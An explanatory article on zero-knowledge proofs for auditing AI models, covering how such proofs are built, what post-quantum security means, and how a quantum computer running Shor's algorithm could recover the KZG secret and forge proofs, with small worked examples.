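# Post-quantum security of zero-knowledge proofs for AI auditing, and why KZG-based schemes lack it

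## What is a zero-knowledge proof about an AI model, and what is it built from?

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The idea dates from the 1980s, but for decades it was practical only for narrow statements, such as a claim to know a secret password. Since the 2010s, researchers have made it fast enough for general computations, including a neural network's calculation of an answer. An AI company can therefore prove which model gave an answer while keeping the model secret. Many systems of this kind rely on KZG, a component that Aniket Kate, Gregory Zaverucha and Ian Goldberg published in 2010. A large quantum computer could break KZG. How much of a proof's security would be lost depends on the parts it is built from.

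### An audit with proofs

Suppose a company sells a model that screens job applications, and an auditor wants to test it for racial bias. The company keeps the model's weights secret, which are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model responds. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) points out that ordinary audits rely on documents the developer supplies, which invites selective reporting. The company could invent the test results. It could also pass the test with a good model and then serve its customers a cheaper one, which *zkLLMPoT* (2026) calls inference-time substitution.

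In an audit with proofs, the company first publishes a commitment c to its weights W, a short value that fixes the weights so that the company cannot swap them later. The auditor sends test applications, and for each application x the company returns the model's answer y and a proof that the weights behind c produce y on x. The auditor checks the proofs and computes the bias figures from the answers. Months later, the auditor can pick a decision the company made about a real applicant and demand a proof for it under the same c. If the company cannot supply one, it fails the challenge. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) described this arrangement in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* and ran its proofs on small models.

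A challenge covers only the decision in question, so the auditor has to sample decisions. If the company uses a substitute model for 5% of its decisions and the auditor challenges 60 at random, the chance of catching at least one substitution is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. Sampling also means the company has to produce fewer proofs, which matters because proving is slow. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that one proof system takes 147.7 seconds to prove a 64-token reply that the same machine generates in less than a tenth of a second. South and colleagues therefore suggest that the company answer at once and prove afterwards.

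No large AI company is known to use zero-knowledge proofs of inference yet. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty mechanisms for overseeing deployed AI models and found these proofs at none of the four vendors it examined. It classified them as "requires R&D", meaning roughly five to ten years away, because generating them takes so much computation.

### What a valid proof establishes

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) writes the claim about a single answer as f(x) − y = 0, where f is the model, x is the public input and y is the public answer. The weights are the "witness", the secret that makes the equation true. In the audit, the company must also show that c was computed from these weights.

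Cryptographers want such a proof to have four properties, including completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the auditor accepts if the company is honest. Soundness means that the auditor rejects a false claim whatever the company sends, except with negligible probability. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023), a standard textbook, distinguishes two strengths of soundness. A proof in the strict sense is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. In an "argument", convincing proofs of false claims exist, but finding one would take an infeasible amount of computation. The short proofs that an AI audit needs are arguments, though almost everyone calls them proofs. Their soundness may not hold against quantum computers, which make some otherwise infeasible computations feasible.

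The audit needs knowledge soundness: a company that convinces the auditor must know weights that match the commitment c and give the output y. Plain soundness guarantees only that such weights exist, which is too weak. A commitment might have 256 bits, while a file of weights has billions, so a huge number of files share the same c. These almost certainly include some that accept a given applicant and some that reject the same person. "There exist weights behind c that give y" is then true for either answer, so proving it doesn't help the auditor. Formally, knowledge soundness means that an efficient procedure able to rewind the prover and ask it new questions could compute the weights from the replies. Since the company cannot feasibly find a second file that matches c, the weights it knows are the ones it committed to.

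The remaining property, zero knowledge, protects the company. Its definition requires a simulator, an efficient program that receives only the public data and produces transcripts the auditor cannot tell apart from real ones. The auditor therefore learns nothing from a real proof that it could not have learned by running the simulator. The simulator does not help a cheating prover, because the simulator is allowed to pick the verifier's questions first and fit the answers to them, while a real prover has to answer questions it has not foreseen. Even with zero knowledge, the model's answers are public in the simplest version of the audit, and a rival could train a copycat model on them. South and colleagues note that their proofs also reveal the model's general architecture.

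None of this shows that the model is safe or fair. South and colleagues write that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If the test set contains hardly any older Black women, the proofs will still confirm a bias figure that misses them. The company may also have trained its model on the test questions. *zkLLMPoT* notes that a proof of inference does not show how the company obtained the weights. Peng and colleagues treat proofs of training as a separate class that proves a different statement.

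### From a neural network to polynomials

Proof systems work on equations in a finite field. The simplest such field consists of the numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by p. Modulo 17, for example, 2·3² + 4 = 22 becomes 5. Division also works in this field. Because 3·6 = 18 leaves remainder 1, dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 6. Systems that use KZG typically need a prime of about 254 bits.

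A model's weights are fractions, so the company first converts them to fixed-point numbers by multiplying each by a scale, say 256, and rounding. The weight 0.37 becomes 95, and −0.5 becomes −128, which the field represents as p − 128. The product of two such numbers is scaled twice, so the calculation must divide it by 256 and round again. Because of this rounding, the proof is about a slightly coarser model than the original, so South and colleagues require only that the answers match within accuracy bounds.

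Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which consists entirely of additions and multiplications. If A·B = C, the entry of C in row i and column j is the sum, over all k, of A(i,k)·B(k,j). Computing C this way for n×n matrices takes n³ multiplications. Checking the result takes far less computation. In Thaler's version of a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, the verifier picks a random field element r, forms the vector v = (1, r, r², …, rⁿ⁻¹) and checks whether C·v equals A·(B·v). This takes about 3n² multiplications. For n = 4,096, the check takes about 50 million multiplications, while the full product takes about 69 billion.

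The test works because two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. Modulo 17, for instance, x² and 3x − 2 agree only at x = 1 and x = 2. Multiplying a row of C by v gives the value at r of the polynomial whose coefficients are the entries of that row. If even one entry of C is wrong, the polynomial for its row differs from the correct one, so the test misses the error for at most n − 1 of the p possible values of r. With n = 4,096 and a 254-bit prime, the chance of missing it is below 2^−240.

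Activation functions, the non-linear steps between the matrix products, need a different method. ReLU, a common activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and no short formula of additions and multiplications can do this in a finite field. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe the usual solution, a lookup argument. The prover and verifier agree on a table of all valid input-output pairs, and the prover shows that each pair in its calculation is in the table. For 16-bit inputs, the table has 65,536 rows. Lookup tables can also handle rounding.

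The model's run is now a long list of field elements (the input, the weights and every intermediate value) and the equations they must satisfy. The company turns this list into polynomials, using the fact that for any n values, exactly one polynomial of degree at most n − 1 takes those values at the points 0, 1, …, n − 1. Certain equations between the polynomials hold at every point if the run is correct and fail at almost every point if it is wrong. Testing these equations at a few random points is therefore enough to check billions of operations.

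### The three parts and their assumptions

The auditor cannot evaluate these polynomials because they contain the secret weights. The company has to report the values instead, and the proof system must prevent it from making them up. Except for one older family, every short non-interactive proof system in Thaler's book does this by combining an interactive protocol about polynomials, a polynomial commitment and the Fiat–Shamir transform.

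**The interactive protocol.** Imagine that the company deposits its polynomials with an incorruptible clerk, who reads out their values at random points chosen by the auditor. Thaler calls such a protocol a polynomial interactive oracle proof. Many of them use the sum-check protocol, which reduces a claim about a huge sum to a claim about one value. Soundness here doesn't depend on anyone's computing power, because it rests on how many points two different polynomials can agree at, which is the same for every prover. However, the company must deposit its polynomials before it learns the auditor's points. Otherwise, it could choose wrong polynomials that agree with the right ones at those points.

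**The polynomial commitment.** No such clerk exists, so the company instead publishes a short commitment to each polynomial and later proves its value at whatever point the auditor chooses. The commitment must be binding, so that the company cannot change the polynomial afterwards. For zero knowledge, it should also be hiding, so that the auditor cannot read the polynomial from it. The commitment makes the proof rely on a computational assumption, and which assumption depends on the cryptography used to build it.

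One building block is a hash function, such as SHA-3. It condenses a file of any length into a short string, often of 256 bits, and nobody knows a feasible way to find a collision, meaning two files with the same string. Ralph Merkle showed in 1979 how to commit to a long list with such a function. The prover hashes the entries in pairs, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one string remains, the root of the Merkle tree. To reveal one entry, the prover sends it along with the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the root. For a list of 2^30 entries, about a billion, the prover sends 30 hashes of 256 bits each, or 960 bytes. To reveal two different values at the same position, the prover would have to find a collision. A Merkle tree only commits the prover to a list, so hash-based proofs also need a test that the list consists of values of a polynomial of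 limited degree.

The other common building block is an elliptic curve. Its points are pairs (x, y) of field elements with y² = x³ + ax + b, for fixed a and b. To add two points, one draws the line through them, finds the third point where it meets the curve, and reflects that point across the horizontal axis. Under this rule, the points form a group, a set in which addition and subtraction obey the usual laws. Adding a point G to itself m times gives mG, which a computer can calculate quickly by repeated doubling, even if m has 250 bits. Finding m from G and mG is the discrete logarithm problem. On well-chosen curves with N points, the best known method for ordinary computers takes about √N steps, or roughly 2^126 for the widely used Curve25519.

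Elliptic curves are useful because one can calculate with numbers one cannot read, since mG + nG = (m + n)G. In Torben Pedersen's 1991 commitment, for example, the prover commits to m by picking a random z and publishing mG + zH, where H is a second point and nobody knows the number t for which H = tG. The random z makes the result look like any other point, so it hides m even from a computer with unlimited power. Binding is weaker, because anyone who works out t can replace z by z + (m − m′)/t and open the same commitment as any other number m′. KZG is also an elliptic-curve commitment, and it adds a pairing, a map that lets the verifier check a multiplication of hidden numbers.

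So far, the auditor has to be present to choose the random points. A record of the exchange would not convince a court or a second auditor, who cannot know that the choices were random. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir solved this problem in 1986 with the **Fiat–Shamir transform**, in which the prover computes each random point, or challenge, by hashing everything it has sent up to that point. The verifier recomputes the hash to check the challenge. If the prover alters a commitment to suit a challenge, the challenge changes too.

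The hash must also cover the statement, which in the audit means c, x and y. Thaler reports that several deployed systems left such data out, which let attackers choose that data last and "prove" false claims. Without a live auditor, the company can also try as many first messages as it likes in private. If each attempt succeeds with probability 2^−60, it can expect to succeed after about 2^60 attempts, so the underlying protocol needs a far smaller error probability than it would with a live auditor. The security argument also assumes that the hash function behaves like a truly random function, an idealisation called the random oracle model that no real function meets exactly. Researchers have constructed protocols that are secure in this model but insecure with every actual hash function, although Thaler, writing in 2023, considered these examples mostly contrived.

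Two quantum algorithms affect these assumptions. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm would let a large quantum computer solve the discrete logarithm problem efficiently, and so break the binding property of commitments such as Pedersen's and KZG. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm reduces a brute-force search through N possibilities to about √N steps. Hash function designers can offset this speedup with longer outputs.

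## What does it mean for a proof to be secure against a quantum computer?

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but has to resist attackers who have quantum ones, so the company and the auditor would keep their present hardware and exchange ordinary files. Scaramuzza and colleagues list post-quantum security among five properties that zero-knowledge proofs need to help validate AI systems. Post-quantum security covers soundness, zero knowledge and binding, and a quantum computer can break one of these without breaking the others.

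### Soundness, zero knowledge and binding

A proof system has post-quantum soundness if any efficient quantum prover has at most a negligible chance of making the auditor accept a false claim. The audit needs post-quantum knowledge soundness, which means that an efficient quantum procedure could obtain the weights from any quantum prover that convinces the auditor.

Post-quantum zero knowledge protects the company from a quantum verifier. *Zero-knowledge against quantum attacks* (Watrous, 2005) requires every efficient quantum verifier to have an efficient quantum simulator that imitates the verifier's output using only public data. Zero knowledge is computational if no efficient quantum procedure can tell the imitation from the real output, and statistical if no procedure can, even with unlimited computing power.

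Post-quantum binding means that an efficient quantum attacker who has published a commitment cannot later open it as a different value. Pedersen's commitment mG + zH hides m even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, but it lacks post-quantum binding because its binding depends on the discrete logarithm problem, which a quantum computer could solve. If the prover instead publishes the pair (zG, mG + zH), the first point fixes z, and z and the second point together fix m, so even an unlimited attacker cannot open the pair as a different number. However, the pair's hiding depends on the discrete logarithm problem, so a quantum computer could work out z from zG, subtract zH from the second point and compute m.

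A complete proof system can likewise lose soundness but keep zero knowledge. PLONK, a widely used system from 2019, normally relies on KZG, so anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can forge its proofs. Sefranek's *How (Not) to Simulate PLONK* proves that its zero knowledge survives. For a computation with n gates over a field of p elements, even an attacker with unlimited computing power can tell real proofs from simulated ones with an advantage of at most (5n + 2)/p. With a billion gates and a 254-bit prime, this is below 2^−220.

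Sefranek's result applies only to versions of PLONK since June 2022. In earlier versions, the prover split a long polynomial into three pieces and committed to them without adding fresh randomness. Sefranek showed that an attacker who can compute discrete logarithms and has two candidate sets of secret values could tell which set the prover used. The repaired version adds random terms that cancel out when the pieces recombine. Sefranek left open whether the old version also leaks information to an attacker with an ordinary computer.

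According to *Certified Everlasting Zero-Knowledge Proof for QMA* (2021), soundness and zero knowledge cannot both hold against unlimited computing power for all of NP, the class of claims with efficiently checkable evidence, unless the "polynomial hierarchy" collapses, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. Pappu (2025), in *Certified-Everlasting Quantum NIZK Proofs*, explains why designers usually choose to make zero knowledge the property that holds against unlimited computing power. Soundness matters only while the verifier is checking the proof, whereas an attacker can break zero knowledge at any time afterwards.

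Pappu also describes a case for the opposite choice, statistical soundness, where the prover is a large corporation with the means to attack hard problems and the verifier is an average user. An AI audit looks much like this, but the short proofs it needs are arguments, which are only computationally sound, so statistical soundness is ruled out. The company can still choose a system with statistical zero knowledge.

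### When the attacker needs the quantum computer

Suppose the company uses a KZG-based system to prove an answer to the auditor in 2026, and the first quantum computer able to compute these discrete logarithms starts running in 2035.

If the auditor checks the proof on the day it arrives, the result stays reliable even if a quantum computer is built later, because the company would have needed one in 2026 to forge the proof. The company's secrets are less safe, because anyone who keeps a copy of the proof can attack it in 2035, and the company cannot recall the copies. If the proof's zero knowledge is statistical, and the commitment c also hides the weights statistically, the copy contains no usable information about the weights. Otherwise, the attacker may learn something about them. By then the model may have little commercial value, but models can memorise personal data, which may still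 be sensitive.

Suppose a court re-checks the archived proof in 2040. The verification program will still accept it, but somebody with a quantum computer could have forged it the week before. A trusted timestamp solves this problem. If it shows that the file existed in 2026, when its maker had no quantum computer, the court has the same reason to believe the proof as the auditor had. Ivezic (2026), in *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug*, makes this point about blockchains, where a trusted order of events can show that a verifier accepted a proof before the break. The timestamp must cover the statement (c, x and y) as well as the proof. It must also withstand quantum attacks, since an elliptic-curve signature on the date would be as easy to forge as the proof.

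A timestamp is not enough for a commitment that has to bind for ten years. Suppose the company publishes c in 2026, and in 2036 the auditor demands a proof about a decision from 2026. Nobody disputes the age of c, but with a quantum computer the company could find different weights that match c and give the recorded answer. A quantum-safe proof system wouldn't help, because the company would truthfully prove that it knows weights that match c and produce y from x, even though they are not the weights it used in 2026.

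Zcash, a cryptocurrency with private payments, has the same problem. It records coins as elliptic-curve commitments called notes. According to *ZIP 2005*, a proposal to change the protocol, the commitments in two of Zcash's payment systems are "not post-quantum binding". Even if Zcash adopted a quantum-safe proof system and rebuilt its list of notes with a suitable hash function, an attacker could spend notes that were never on the list. In July 2026, Zcash began deriving the randomness in new notes differently, so that owners can recover those notes in a future protocol if the present one must shut down. Ivezic points out that coins left in the older systems do not get this protection. The company in the audit would likewise have to replace c with a quantum-safe commitment while c still binds.

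### Why a hard problem is not enough

Shor's algorithm does not work against a commitment built from a hash function, but that alone does not establish that a proof system using the commitment is sound. Cryptographers argue for soundness with a reduction, a procedure that would use any successful cheater to solve a problem believed to be hard. Many reductions work only if the cheater is an ordinary computer.

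Joe Kilian's 1992 protocol, a forerunner of today's hash-based proofs, shows why. The prover writes a very long proof that a verifier can check by reading a few random positions, and commits to it with a Merkle tree. The verifier then picks some positions and the prover reveals them. To prove soundness, the reduction saves the prover's state just after the commitment and queries some positions. It then repeatedly rewinds the prover to that state and queries others, until it has collected most of the long proof. Either the entries fit together into a convincing long proof, which cannot exist for a false claim, or the prover has revealed two different entries for the same position, which requires a hash collision.

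A quantum prover may be impossible to rewind in this way. Its memory can be in a superposition, a combination of many bit strings. Measuring the memory yields one of these strings at random and usually destroys the rest. Reading the prover's first answer may therefore leave it unable to give another. The reduction also cannot save a copy of the prover's state beforehand, because the no-cloning theorem rules out copying an unknown quantum state.

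*Post-Quantum Succinct Arguments* (Chiesa, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the prover answers the first question correctly with a small probability ε. The expected total number of correct answers is at most 1/(2 − 2ε), or about one half, no matter how many questions follow. An earlier technique by Dominique Unruh guarantees only a probability of about ε^(2k−1) of getting k correct answers in a row. For ε = 1/2 and k = 100, this probability is 2^−199, and the reduction for Kilian's protocol typically needs far more than 100 answers.

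Ambainis, Rosmanis and Unruh showed in *Quantum Attacks on Classical Proof Systems* (2014) that the protocols themselves can fail, so the problem is not just that cryptographers lacked the right proof technique. Their attacker commits to something and holds a superposition of all valid question-and-answer pairs for that commitment. When the verifier asks a question, the attacker uses a variant of Grover's search to steer the superposition towards pairs containing that question, then measures it to get the answer. The measurement destroys the superposition, so the attacker can answer any one question but cannot answer a second. In the protocols they studied, computing the prover's secret takes two answers, so the attacker can convince the verifier without knowing the secret.

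The same trick defeats the usual definition of binding, which requires that no attacker can produce two different openings of one commitment. A commitment can meet this definition and still let a quantum attacker choose a message after committing, then open the commitment to that message once. These attacks need specially designed oracles (black boxes that answer queries), so they do not show that any real protocol is insecure. However, they imply that a security proof must either use a technique that would fail in the presence of such oracles or assume more about the protocol.

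### Collapse-binding and quantum rewinding

*Computationally binding quantum commitments* (Unruh, 2015) proposed a stricter definition called collapse-binding. The attacker produces a commitment and a superposition of messages with valid openings. A referee either measures the message or leaves it alone, then hands everything back. The attacker outputs a bit b to guess whether the referee measured. The commitment is collapse-binding if, for every efficient quantum attacker, the probability that b = 1 differs only negligibly between the two cases.

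If only one message could open the commitment, measuring it would change nothing. Under collapse-binding, several messages may be possible, but the attacker cannot produce a superposition of them that it could distinguish from the single message left after a measurement. This excludes the attack by Ambainis and colleagues, which needs an intact superposition to open the commitment as a message of the attacker's choice. The attacker would lose that ability after a measurement, and could therefore detect that the measurement had happened, which collapse-binding rules out.

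The corresponding property for hash functions is called collapsing, which is stronger than collision resistance. A Merkle tree built with a collapsing hash function has the binding property Kilian's protocol needs. Unruh proved that a random function is collapsing and conjectured the same of SHA-3. According to *A Review of Quantum and Hybrid Quantum / Classical Blockchain Protocols* (2019), later work showed that the constructions behind SHA-2 and SHA-3 are collapsing if their inner functions meet certain conditions. *On the Necessity of Collapsing for Post-Quantum and Quantum Commitments* presents a protocol that is secure against quantum attackers exactly when its commitment is collapse-binding, so no weaker definition would be enough in general.

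Alessandro Chiesa, Fermi Ma, Nicholas Spooner and Mark Zhandry found a way to rewind a quantum prover when the hash function is collapsing. The reduction only has to restore the prover's chance of answering the next question, not its original state. After recording an answer, the reduction tests whether the prover would still succeed with probability at least ε. If the test fails, the reduction repeats the measurement that disturbed the state, which changes the state again, and then repeats the test. On average, a constant number of measurements is enough. The collapsing property ensures that reading a correct answer causes no detectable disturbance. Nobody knows how to carry out the exact test efficiently, so their 2021 paper uses an approximate one.

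Kilian's protocol is therefore sound against quantum provers if its hash function is collapsing. Such functions exist if learning with errors, a problem about lattices, is hard for quantum computers. Kilian's protocol itself is impractical because the long proofs are far too large. *Quantum Rewinding for IOP-Based Succinct Arguments* (Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues, 2024) extended the technique to protocols with many rounds, the type that practical hash-based proofs are built from.

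Zero-knowledge simulators often rewind too, but they rewind the verifier. Watrous showed in 2005 how to rewind quantum verifiers for a large class of protocols. Sefranek's simulator for PLONK doesn't need to rewind, because the verifier of a non-interactive proof sends no messages.

### The quantum random oracle model

The rewinding results of 2021 and 2024 apply to proofs in which the prover and verifier exchange messages live. A proof that the auditor can archive uses the Fiat–Shamir transform, and its security argument relies on the random oracle model. In the original version of that model, the attacker can only query the hash function, one input at a time. *Random Oracles in a Quantum World* (Boneh, Dagdelen and colleagues, 2010) argues that this is unrealistic, because an attacker with a quantum computer can run the code of a real hash function on a superposition of inputs.

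In the quantum random oracle model, an attacker can send the oracle a superposition of inputs, Σ αₓ|x⟩, where αₓ determines how likely a measurement is to yield x. The oracle returns Σ αₓ|x, H(x)⟩, which pairs each input with its hash. One query can involve every possible input, but measuring the result gives only one pair.

Several standard security arguments fail when an attacker can query the hash function on a superposition of inputs. In a typical argument, the attacker makes q queries, and the reduction hides an instance of the hard problem in the answer to one of them. The attacker uses that answer for its forgery with probability 1/q. If every query covers exponentially many inputs, the attacker almost certainly won't use a single planted answer. Boneh and colleagues constructed a protocol that is secure against quantum attackers limited to querying one input at a time, but insecure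 with every actual hash function.

Zhandry's "compressed oracle" (2019) lets cryptographers keep a quantum record of the attacker's queries. As *Online-Extractability in the Quantum Random-Oracle Model* (2021) explains, the attacker cannot tell this oracle from a random one as long as nobody disturbs the record. Also in 2019, Chiesa, Peter Manohar and Spooner proved that non-interactive hash-based proofs are sound in the quantum random oracle model if the underlying protocol has round-by-round soundness. Roughly, this means that in each round, a prover with a false claim has only a negligible chance of reaching a position from which it could still convince the verifier.

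### "No known attack" and "proved secure"

Developers who call a proof system post-quantum may mean only that nobody knows a quantum attack on it, usually because it avoids discrete logarithms and factoring. Or they may mean that somebody has proved it secure under a stated assumption. Such a security proof shows that any efficient quantum attack on the system would violate the assumption, for instance by solving learning with errors or distinguishing the two cases in Unruh's definition.

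In their 2024 paper, Chiesa and colleagues found few security proofs of this kind for short proof systems. Many designs rely on problems that are plausibly hard for quantum computers, but their security proofs cover only classical attackers. Some lattice-based designs assume that a prover who succeeds must know the secret, which removes the need to rewind. Researchers have since refuted many of these assumptions, some with classical methods and others with quantum ones.

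Ivezic recommends that auditors record whether a system's use of Fiat–Shamir has a security proof only in the classical random oracle model, has one that also holds in the quantum model under stated conditions, or has not been analysed at all. Many deployed systems appear to be in the last group. A security proof for the design doesn't cover mistakes in the software. In March 2026, for example, the security firm OtterSec reported that six proof systems had left a value out of the Fiat–Shamir hash.

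## How does a KZG commitment work, and how does a quantum computer break it?

With KZG, a prover can commit to a polynomial of very high degree by publishing a single elliptic-curve point, and can prove the polynomial's value at any input by sending one more. The scheme is secure only if nobody knows a particular number, τ (tau). A large quantum computer could calculate τ from the scheme's public data, and anyone who knows τ can forge a proof that a committed polynomial takes any value they choose.

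### Setup, commitment, opening and check

The KZG scheme, from Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg's *Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications*, relies on a fact from school algebra: a polynomial f takes the value y at z exactly when X − z divides f(X) − y without remainder. The prover can therefore prove f(z) = y by showing that (f(X) − y)/(X − z) is a polynomial. KZG tests this at one point, τ, which neither the prover nor the verifier knows.

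In the setup, somebody picks τ at random and publishes the points

G, τG, τ²G, …, τᵈG,

where d is the highest degree the scheme will support. The setup also publishes H and τH, two points from a second group that forms a pairing with the first. The person who picked τ then deletes it.

To commit to f(X) = f₀ + f₁X + … + f_dXᵈ, the prover multiplies each published point by the matching coefficient and adds the results:

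C = f₀·G + f₁·τG + … + f_d·τᵈG = f(τ)G.

The prover has now computed f(τ)G without knowing τ or f(τ).

The auditor picks a point z. The prover replies with the value y = f(z), computes the quotient q(X) = (f(X) − y)/(X − z), and commits to q in the same way. The resulting commitment, π = q(τ)G, is the opening proof.

The auditor now has to check that f(τ) − y = q(τ)·(τ − z), but has these three quantities only in hidden form, inside the points C − yG, π and τH − zH. Adding points cannot multiply two hidden numbers. The pairing e can, because e(aG, bH) = e(G, H)^(ab) for all a and b. The auditor therefore accepts if

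e(C − yG, H) = e(π, τH − zH).

The exponent on the left is f(τ) − y, and the one on the right is q(τ)·(τ − z).

In a small example, the group has 17 elements, so the multiples of G behave like the numbers modulo 17, and τ = 5. The setup publishes G, 5G and 8G, since 5² = 25 leaves remainder 8. To commit to f = 3 + 2X + X², the prover computes 3G + 2·5G + 8G = 21G = 4G, which agrees with f(5) = 38 = 4 modulo 17. The auditor asks for f(2), and the prover answers 11. Because f(X) − 11 = X² + 2X − 8 = (X − 2)(X + 4), the quotient is X + 4, and the prover sends 5G + 4G = 9G. The check compares 4 − 11 = −7 with (5 − 2)·9 = 27. Both are 10 modulo 17, so the auditor accepts.

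### Why a cheater without τ fails

Suppose the prover falsely claims that f(2) is 7. Dividing f(X) − 7 by X − 2 gives X + 4 with a remainder of 4, so the proof would have to include the term 4/(τ − 2). The prover can use the published points to build any polynomial in τ up to degree d, but not a fraction with τ in the denominator.

The strong Diffie–Hellman assumption makes this precise. It is the assumption that no efficient algorithm, given G, τG, …, τᵈG, can output a number c together with the point (1/(τ + c))G, except with negligible probability. The attacker may choose c freely, so a huge number of answers are correct. The assumption is therefore stronger than the assumption that discrete logarithms are hard.

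A prover who could open one commitment to two different values would violate the assumption. If proofs π and π′ pass the check at z for different values y and y′, then (τ − z)π = C − yG and (τ − z)π′ = C − y′G. Subtracting gives (τ − z)(π − π′) = (y′ − y)G. Dividing π − π′ by y′ − y yields (1/(τ − z))G, the forbidden point with c = −z.

Anyone who found two different polynomials with the same commitment could even recover τ itself. *Polynomial Commitment Schemes*, an online textbook chapter, explains that such polynomials agree at τ, so τ is a root of their difference and can be found with standard methods for factoring polynomials.

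Palak and Haines (2025) checked KZG's security proofs by computer in *Formalisation of the KZG polynomial commitment schemes in EasyCrypt* and clarified several points in the original claims. The argument about two openings never rewinds the attacker, so it also applies to quantum attackers. But it relies on an assumption that is false for anyone who can compute discrete logarithms, because they can find τ and calculate 1/(τ + c) directly.

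### Why KZG became popular

On BLS12-381, a widely used pairing curve, a commitment and an opening proof each take 48 bytes, whatever the polynomial's degree. Verifying an opening takes about two pairings. A Merkle tree opening grows with the length of the list and can reveal only entries on it, while KZG can prove a polynomial's value at any point in the field.

One KZG proof can also cover several values. In an example from zkSecurity's *Variants of KZG*, the polynomial X³ + 2X + 1 takes the values 4 and 13 at the points 1 and 2. The straight line through these values is 9X − 5. Subtracting it from the polynomial and dividing by (X − 1)(X − 2) gives X + 3 with no remainder, so a commitment to X + 3 proves both values. The sum of the commitments to f and g is a commitment to f + g, so a verifier can merge claims about many polynomials into one by multiplying each by a random factor and adding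 the results.

These savings make the complete proofs tiny. *SoK*, a survey of trusted setups by Wang, Cohney and Bonneau, lists a PLONK proof as seven curve points and seven field elements, or about 560 bytes on BLS12-381 for a computation of any size. They consider schemes without a trusted setup significantly less efficient, and nobody has yet found one in which both the proof size and the verifier's work stay constant. With KZG, the prover's work still grows in proportion to the polynomial's degree, and so does the list of public points, which takes about 50 megabytes for a million coefficients.

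### Forging a proof with τ

Someone who knows τ can divide by τ − z. To claim that the polynomial behind C takes the value y′ at z, the forger computes

π = (1/(τ − z))·(C − y′G),

and the check passes for every y′. In the example, the forger claims f(2) = 7 and needs the hidden number (4 − 7)/(5 − 2) = −3/3 = −1, which is 16 modulo 17. The auditor compares 4 − 7 = −3 with 3·16 = 48. Both are 14 modulo 17, so the auditor accepts the false value.

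No check of the commitment and proof could expose the forgery, because an honest prover who had committed to 9 − X would send the same ones. That polynomial has the value 4 at τ = 5, so its commitment is also 4G, and its value at 2 is 7, as the forger claimed. A KZG commitment fixes only the polynomial's value at τ, so the scheme is binding only as long as nobody can find a second polynomial with the same value there.

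An attacker who can forge openings can forge a complete proof. Suppose a proof system requires A(X)·B(X) − D(X) = Q(X)·Z(X), where Z is a fixed public polynomial, and tests this equation at a random point z. The attacker uses four arbitrary curve points as the commitments to A, B, D and Q, and hashes them to obtain z, as in the Fiat–Shamir transform. The attacker then picks values for A(z), B(z) and D(z), solves the equation for Q(z), and forges the four openings. Hashing the statement along with the commitments doesn't prevent this, because the attacker chooses the values after learning z.

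A company that knew τ could therefore forge a proof that its committed model approved an applicant the model had rejected. Forging a proof doesn't require knowing the model's weights, so a competitor who knew τ could produce a valid-looking proof that the company's model had given a discriminatory answer. The company could not refute it from the proof alone.

### How Shor's algorithm finds τ

Finding τ from G and τG is a discrete logarithm problem, which takes an ordinary computer about √N steps in a group of N elements. Shor's algorithm avoids this search by finding a repeating pattern instead.

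Let Q be the public point τG, and let F(a, b) = aG + bQ, where a and b run from 0 to N − 1. Since Q = τG, F(a, b) equals (a + τb)G. Adding τ to a and subtracting 1 from b leaves this value unchanged, so F(a + τ, b − 1) = F(a, b). The function therefore repeats, and the step in a is the secret τ. *Shor's discrete logarithm quantum algorithm for elliptic curves* (Proos and Zalka, 2008) describes this as a two-dimensional version of the period finding that Shor uses to factor numbers.

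With N = 17 and τ = 5, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. The quantum computer prepares two registers in a superposition of all 17 × 17 = 289 pairs (a, b).
2. It computes F(a, b) for the whole superposition in a third register and measures that register. If the result is the point 4G, the first two registers now hold only the 17 pairs with a + 5b = 4 modulo 17, such as (4, 0), (16, 1), (11, 2) and (6, 3). From each pair to the next, a falls by 5. Measuring the registers now would be useless, because it would give just one random pair.
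3. The computer applies a quantum Fourier transform to both registers. It produces a superposition of new pairs (u, v), in which the weight of each pair is a sum of 17 contributions, one from each old pair. One can picture the contributions as arrows of equal length, each turned by (v − 5u)/17 of a full circle relative to the one before. If v = 5u modulo 17, all the arrows point the same way and add up. Otherwise they spread evenly around the circle and cancel out.
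4. Only pairs with v = 5u are left, so a measurement gives one of them, for example (7, 1). An ordinary computer then divides v by u. Because 7·5 = 35 leaves remainder 1, the result of 1/7 is 5, which is τ.

The algorithm fails if u is 0, which has a 1 in 17 chance of happening here and a negligible chance on a real curve. A practical machine would use a Fourier transform whose size is a power of two, so its results would only approximate the right pairs. Proos and Zalka show that, on a noise-free machine, rounding these results and doing some extra work on an ordinary computer finds the secret in a single run with probability close to 1. The attacker can check the answer by computing τG and comparing it with the published point.

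The number of steps in Shor's algorithm grows roughly as n³ for an n-bit group. Shor's paper, *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, covered multiplication modulo a prime and noted that the method uses few special properties of that group. *Quantum algorithms for algebraic problems* (2008) says the group must be cyclic, with a unique representation for each element and easily computed products and inverses. The groups used for KZG meet all of these conditions because provers and verifiers also have to compute in them, so choosing a different curve cannot stop the algorithm.

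### One computation breaks the whole setup

An attacker with a quantum computer has to run Shor's algorithm once for each victim's key to forge digital signatures, but KZG users share their public points, so a single run breaks the scheme for all of them. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) call this an on-setup attack in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. After that run, forging proofs takes only an ordinary computer and τ, which the attacker can sell to people without access to a quantum computer.

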